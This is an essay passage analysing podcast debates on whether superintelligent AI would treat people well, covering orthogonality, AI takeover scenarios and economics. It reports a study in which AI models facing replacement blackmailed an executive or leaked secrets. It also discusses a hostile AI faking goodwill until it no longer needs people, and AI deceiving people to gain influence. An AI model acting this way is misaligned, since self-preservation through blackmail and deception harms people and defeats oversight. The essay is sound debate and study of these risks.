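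One possible answer about neurons, from Scarfe's guests, is that "neural network calculus" describes the brain but isn't what the brain is. Descartes compared the nervous system to the hydraulic machines in French royal gardens. Later scientists compared it to a telegraph network, then a telephone switchboard, and now a computer. Chirimuuta suspects that human-like AI seems inevitable partly because people have long treated minds as mechanisms, though she says she isn't arguing that it is impossible. This history is a good reason for caution, but old metaphors can be partly right. In a popular comment on *Why Every Brain Metaphor in History Has Been Wrong*, a viewer pointed out that telegraphs and switchboards also process information, and that the same computation can run on water pipes, a chip or a brain.

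The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach defends that last idea in the episode. Minecraft runs on a Mac or a PC, and a character inside the game couldn't tell which. Bach concludes that software is a real pattern with effects of its own. Scarfe thinks Chirimuuta would object that the two machines are doing the same thing only in our description, since their voltages and electrons are different. That objection is too broad, because no two human brains are physically alike either, and we have no trouble saying that two people both understand English.

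John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, offered a more practical standard. He separates prediction from understanding, and defines understanding as the ability to predict from a set of facts small enough to fit on an index card and pass on to another person. His own system predicted some 200 million protein structures, but people still had to supply the understanding. GPT-6 Astra came closer to his standard when it wrote out the mechanics of the ARC games as logical rules, although Jumper's definition also requires a person to understand those rules.

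For the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the answer would depend on why we are asking. A school that has become a hospital is the same building to someone who needs directions, but a different one to someone looking for a classroom. Similarly, an employer who asks whether an AI understands engineering may only need to know whether the bridges it designs stay up. This approach works less well for Israetel's upload, because whether anyone would be conscious to enjoy life in the cloud doesn't seem to depend on who is asking or why.

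## Whether a superintelligence would treat people well

Israetel agrees with Shapira that AI could kill almost everyone. He told Shapira in spring 2026 that it could do so by, as a loose guess, the early to mid 2030s, and that "if ASI really wants to kill us, we're not gonna stop it." He is optimistic because he thinks a superintelligence won't want to kill people.

Israetel and Scarfe spent 29 minutes on the subject, but the show's notes list topics rather than arguments. Israetel made his fullest case, which had six premises, on Doom Debates in 2026.

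1. A superintelligence will be able to revise its own goals, so a mistake in its original design won't bind it.
2. It will want to survive for a very long time, perhaps billions of years.
3. Living people and ecosystems will teach it more than their destruction would.
4. Improving a complex system is the hardest test of understanding it, so the AI will want to help people flourish.
5. It will depend on human industry at first, so an early attack would be irrational.
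6. It will start from the decent values that its makers train in.

Israetel argues that the possibility of aliens gives a superintelligence a reason to be curious for the sake of its own survival. It can't know whether aliens exist or are friendly, so it should become as clever as possible before it meets any. Nothing else in the solar system is as complex as life on Earth, he says, so destroying it would deprive the AI of its best source of learning. The AI would also have learned about the world mostly from human data, and it couldn't be sure that people had got things right. Sceptics make a similar point about language models that have only read about the world, and Israetel's argument here depends on it.

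He illustrates the claim about improvement with a hospital example, saying that killing a patient takes no skill, stabilising one takes a lot, and making a complex system better than it was takes the most. He told Shapira that all this would hold even for a "Machiavellian" AI that cared only about itself.

The premises don't all protect people at the same time. An AI that can rewrite its goals can also drop the kindness its makers gave it, and Israetel accepts that it could "totally just unweave that". If it does, and it no longer needs human workers, people's safety depends on whether they are worth studying. In May 2025, he and Shapira spent 24 minutes debating whether AI would keep people around for that reason, longer than they spent on any other topic in that debate.

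### Scarfe and agency

Scarfe's published doubts are mostly about whether AI could become superintelligent, rather than whether it would treat people well. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, he had rejected Tegmark's view that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius", and he regards even coding agents as automation. If he is right, an AI has no wishes of its own, and people should worry about whoever instructs it.

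His eight-minute exchange with Israetel on agency is titled "What is True Agency?", though the show notes don't record either man's answer. In a thin sense, an agent is anything that chooses actions because they lead to some outcome, as a chess program does. In a fuller sense, an agent also decides which outcomes are worth pursuing. Shapira's fears require only the thin sense, because a system that is very good at reaching outcomes is dangerous if someone gives it a bad goal. Israetel's reassurance requires the fuller sense, because his superintelligence has to examine a bad goal and give it up. Doubts about whether AI has true agency therefore weaken Israetel's reassurance more than Shapira's warning.

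### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence helps the agent work out how to get it. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

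Israetel thinks this is absurd. He says even ChatGPT will tell you it's ridiculous, so something far wiser would surely notice. People already overrule their instincts. When he is thirsty in an airport customs line, he doesn't run past the guards to the drinking fountain, and Buddhist monks have sat still while they burned to death.

But in both examples a stronger goal overrides a weaker one. The thirsty traveller still wants water, but not getting shot matters more to him. The monks cared about something more than their bodies. As Shapira pointed out, you can treat a mixture of goals as one big goal. An AI that wanted paperclips above all could understand why people find this silly and still have no reason to change unless it wanted something else more.

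Shapira has catalogued 83 "stops on the doom train", or points at which someone might reject the argument that AI will kill us. In the debate, Shapira said that Israetel's stop was the orthogonality thesis. Israetel disagreed, saying he claimed only that a clever and selfish AI would use people for "their maximum value", not that intelligence makes an AI nice. That argument is compatible with the thesis because it is about how an AI would pursue its goals. His remarks about paperclips are incompatible with it, and they are the weaker part of his case. They resemble an argument that Shapira discussed with a guest, Lumpenspace, in another debate, where Shapira called the thesis the core disagreement. The argument was that paperclips won't happen because they are boring, but an AI that wanted paperclips presumably wouldn't find them boring.

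Shapira also compared an AI to a car. Most of it is the engine, a general ability to find ways to reach outcomes, and a much smaller part steers. He argued that if a developer got one minus sign wrong in the steering, the engine would work just as well in the wrong direction. Israetel replied that this was inconsistent, because if one wrong sign can turn the AI, people can find the same weak point and turn it back. He added that a superintelligence would notice the error and ask, "Did you mean to do that?"

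However, a mistake made before release may be much harder, or even impossible, to correct once the system is running and can defend itself. The AI might also notice the error without fixing it. Israetel imagined its wiser part observing, "I don't have a dog in the fight, but that's not it." If that part really has no stake in the outcome, it has no reason to fix the steering.

Israetel argues well against the idea of a machine with a grudge, which the phrase "kill all humans" suggests. Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky about AI and extinction, makes an argument that doesn't require a grudge. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he says that an AI could achieve most objectives better in a transformed world, and that people wouldn't survive most of the transformations. Shapira describes an AI that runs the Earth as a factory at 300 degrees Celsius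 because factories work best at that temperature. To answer Soares and Shapira, Israetel has to show that a habitable Earth would be worth more to the AI than the factory.

### How long people stay useful

At first, a superintelligence in a data centre would need people to mine lithium and tantalum, make chips and keep the power on. Israetel compares an early attack on them to the fable of the scorpion that stings the frog carrying it across a river. He adds that the start would be a bad time to attack because the AI will never be weaker than it is then.

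This is a convincing reason for an AI not to attack early, but it also gives a hostile AI a reason to wait until it no longer needs us. Israetel told Shapira that an AI with hostile plans would "fake it like it loves all of us until the very end." If so, years of good behaviour from an AI that still needs us would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

Israetel also appeals to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's point that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI that can earn 100 units an hour designing chips shouldn't spend time sweeping floors if it can pay a person 1 unit an hour to do it. Shapira objected that Ricardo's argument leaves out the option of killing your trading partner and taking their land. Israetel answered that conquest uses up resources too, but he agreed that people's usefulness would keep shrinking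 until about 2040, when it would be "very tiny". Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but for most of them, the work they could do was no longer worth the cost of feed to farmers.

That leaves study, and Israetel himself raised a serious problem with it. He said that once an AI had recorded the Earth "down to near atomic or even atomic level precision", it could destroy the original. He expects many people to be living in the cloud by then, but that is reassuring only if functionalism is true and a copy of a person is still that person.

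The author's own illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the timing might work. Suppose that studying humanity is worth 10 units a year to the AI, that this value halves every decade as the AI learns, and that sparing humanity costs 1 unit a year in land and energy. After t years, the yearly value is

10 × (1/2)^(t/10)

It falls to 1 when t = 10 × log₂(10), or after about 33 years. From then on, a superintelligence loses more than it gains by sparing people. Doubling the starting value to 20 delays this by only ten years.

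Israetel's best answer is that neither the value of people to an AI nor what it gives up to keep them has to follow this pattern. Life keeps producing new things, so the value might level off. He suggested that an AI might leave some shrimp alone just to see what they evolve into. If the value never falls below 2 units, keeping people always remains worthwhile. The AI could also give up less over time, because once it had spread to other stars it would have little need for the Earth's energy. If the amount it gives up halves every decade along with the value, people always remain worth ten times that amount.

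Shapira doubts that this is the right comparison. He says that to an AI, the Earth is like a hard drive, and whatever is on it now has to compete with everything else the AI could put there. An AI also wouldn't need all eight billion people in order to study them. It might learn enough from a few thousand in an enclosure. Scientists learn a lot from mice, but few of us would say that this makes them treat mice well.

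Israetel's claim about improvement supports the case that a superintelligence would treat people well, since an AI that practised on us by making us healthier would be better for us than one that only watched. But an AI might improve people to suit its own purposes, as breeders do with wheat. Israetel expects superintelligence to start "aligning us to it" eventually, and he thinks we should want that.

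### Many reasons and many AIs

Israetel gets such a low P(doom) by multiplying the chances that each of his reasons is wrong. If each chance is 1%, the chance that three reasons are all wrong is one in a million. He is right that they would all have to be wrong, but multiplying these chances works only if the errors are unrelated. Suppose the first reason has a 1% chance of being wrong, the second has a 50% chance if the first is wrong, and the third has a 50% chance if both are wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400, which is 2,500 times higher. Israetel's reasons look related, because an AI that cared little about learning would have no use for studying people or for practising on them.

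He also expects many superintelligences instead of one. He argued that a rogue copy of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would have to defeat every copy of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and all the other Groks, and that the defenders would have more computing power. Shapira granted that defenders might keep winning in computer security. He was more worried about an AI that works through people, by phoning them, deceiving them or building a social movement. Israetel replied that people would have their own AIs to warn them, though that depends on those AIs staying on their side.

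### Values from training

Israetel thinks a superintelligence would treat people well, because he considers today's chatbots kinder than any person. He compares giving such an AI power to making an unusually kind person king. Shapira agrees that chatbots reason well about morality, but he expects more powerful systems to choose moves simply because they win, as the Go program AlphaGo did. He cites Steven Byrnes, whom he had interviewed about the prospect of "ruthless, sociopathic ASI".

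Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which Machine Learning Street Talk cites in the "Kill All Humans" chapter, had already found some evidence of ruthlessness. It tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. When the models faced replacement, or when the company's aims conflicted with the goal they had been given, some of them blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets. Some acknowledged that this was unethical and did it anyway. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few good options, so they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. But a model can evidently understand ethics without following it. A wish to survive also looks less reassuring than it does in Israetel's argument, because in some tests the threat of replacement alone prompted blackmail.

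The companies want better behaviour than this. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, which Shapira compares to asking a genie for more time, more wishes and the wisdom to make them. He thinks the companies have taken on more than they can manage, partly because they understand so little of the inner workings of the systems they train. Israetel agreed that the models are partly black boxes but said that people are too. He is right, but this is also a problem for his kind king, because people can't see inside a king either and have often misjudged one before he had power.

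Israetel also trusts the companies' "cascading fail-safes", and he expects a superintelligence to contain a quadrillion agents that check one another. These checks are worth much less if the agents have the same training, because they may then make the same mistakes. An AI from a rival company would be a better check, though it might have learnt from much the same text.

### China and regulation

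If an AI's values come from its makers, it matters who makes it. Israetel said that giving power to an AI with the values of Mao or Stalin "could end really poorly", and he strongly distrusts the Chinese government. But he disagreed when Shapira suggested that a Chinese breakthrough could lead to doom. He said that American intelligence would soon steal any new method, and that China was at least six months behind. He added that China would need years to turn a lead in AI into a bigger economy and then a stronger army, and that the United States would keep advancing during that time.

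Israetel and Scarfe discussed regulation and China together for just under eight minutes. People usually connect the two because they fear that strict American rules would let China overtake the United States. Israetel's answer to Shapira weakens that argument, because if a country needs years to turn a lead in AI into military dominance, the United States can probably spend a few months on testing without letting China gain that dominance.

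He also thinks companies already have good reasons to be careful. He told Shapira that if a company's AI went badly wrong, the company would face lawsuits, terrible publicity and the loss of its users' trust, much as Tesla does whenever one of its cars crashes while driving itself. This is a sensible point about ordinary accidents, but it is less persuasive about a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its assets, and nobody would survive the worst catastrophe to sue it.

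### Jobs, ownership and inequality

A superintelligence could be kind to people and still leave most of the benefits to a few of them. For the chapter on economics, which raises the question "Will We Be Useless?", Machine Learning Street Talk lists two books about different problems. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would give people's lives meaning if machines did everything better. In *Technofeudalism*, the economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that the owners of digital platforms collect rent from everyone who depends on the platforms, much as feudal lords did with land. Varoufakis's problem is more urgent because people need an income before they can enjoy not having to work.

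Israetel's expectations for 2040 make this concern even more urgent. If human labour is worth very little to AI by then, it will also be worth very little to an employer who can use AI instead. Comparative advantage means that people will still have something to sell, but they may not earn enough from it to live on. The owners of the data centres would do well, and everyone else would depend on tax-funded support or generosity. On a small scale, if the staff at Israetel's own company really are producing ten times as much with Claude, its owners have a large say in how much of the gain goes into wages.

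His argument about security adds to the problem. He doesn't fear a lone criminal with a corrupted AI, partly because governments and big corporations can afford the chips and such a person can't. But most law-abiding people can't afford them either, so the concentration of computing power that protects them from the criminal also leaves them dependent on whoever owns it.

Transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance people, could extend inequality to people's bodies and minds. Drugs such as retatrutide usually get cheaper once other companies can copy them, and people who get a weight-loss drug late mainly miss its benefits while they wait. Early access to cognitive enhancement could matter more, because people could use their improved minds to secure the next upgrade as well. Israetel told Shapira that a superintelligence would make people healthier, cleverer and more peaceful, partly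 so that they could build it better data centres. An AI with that motive might well enhance engineers before other people.
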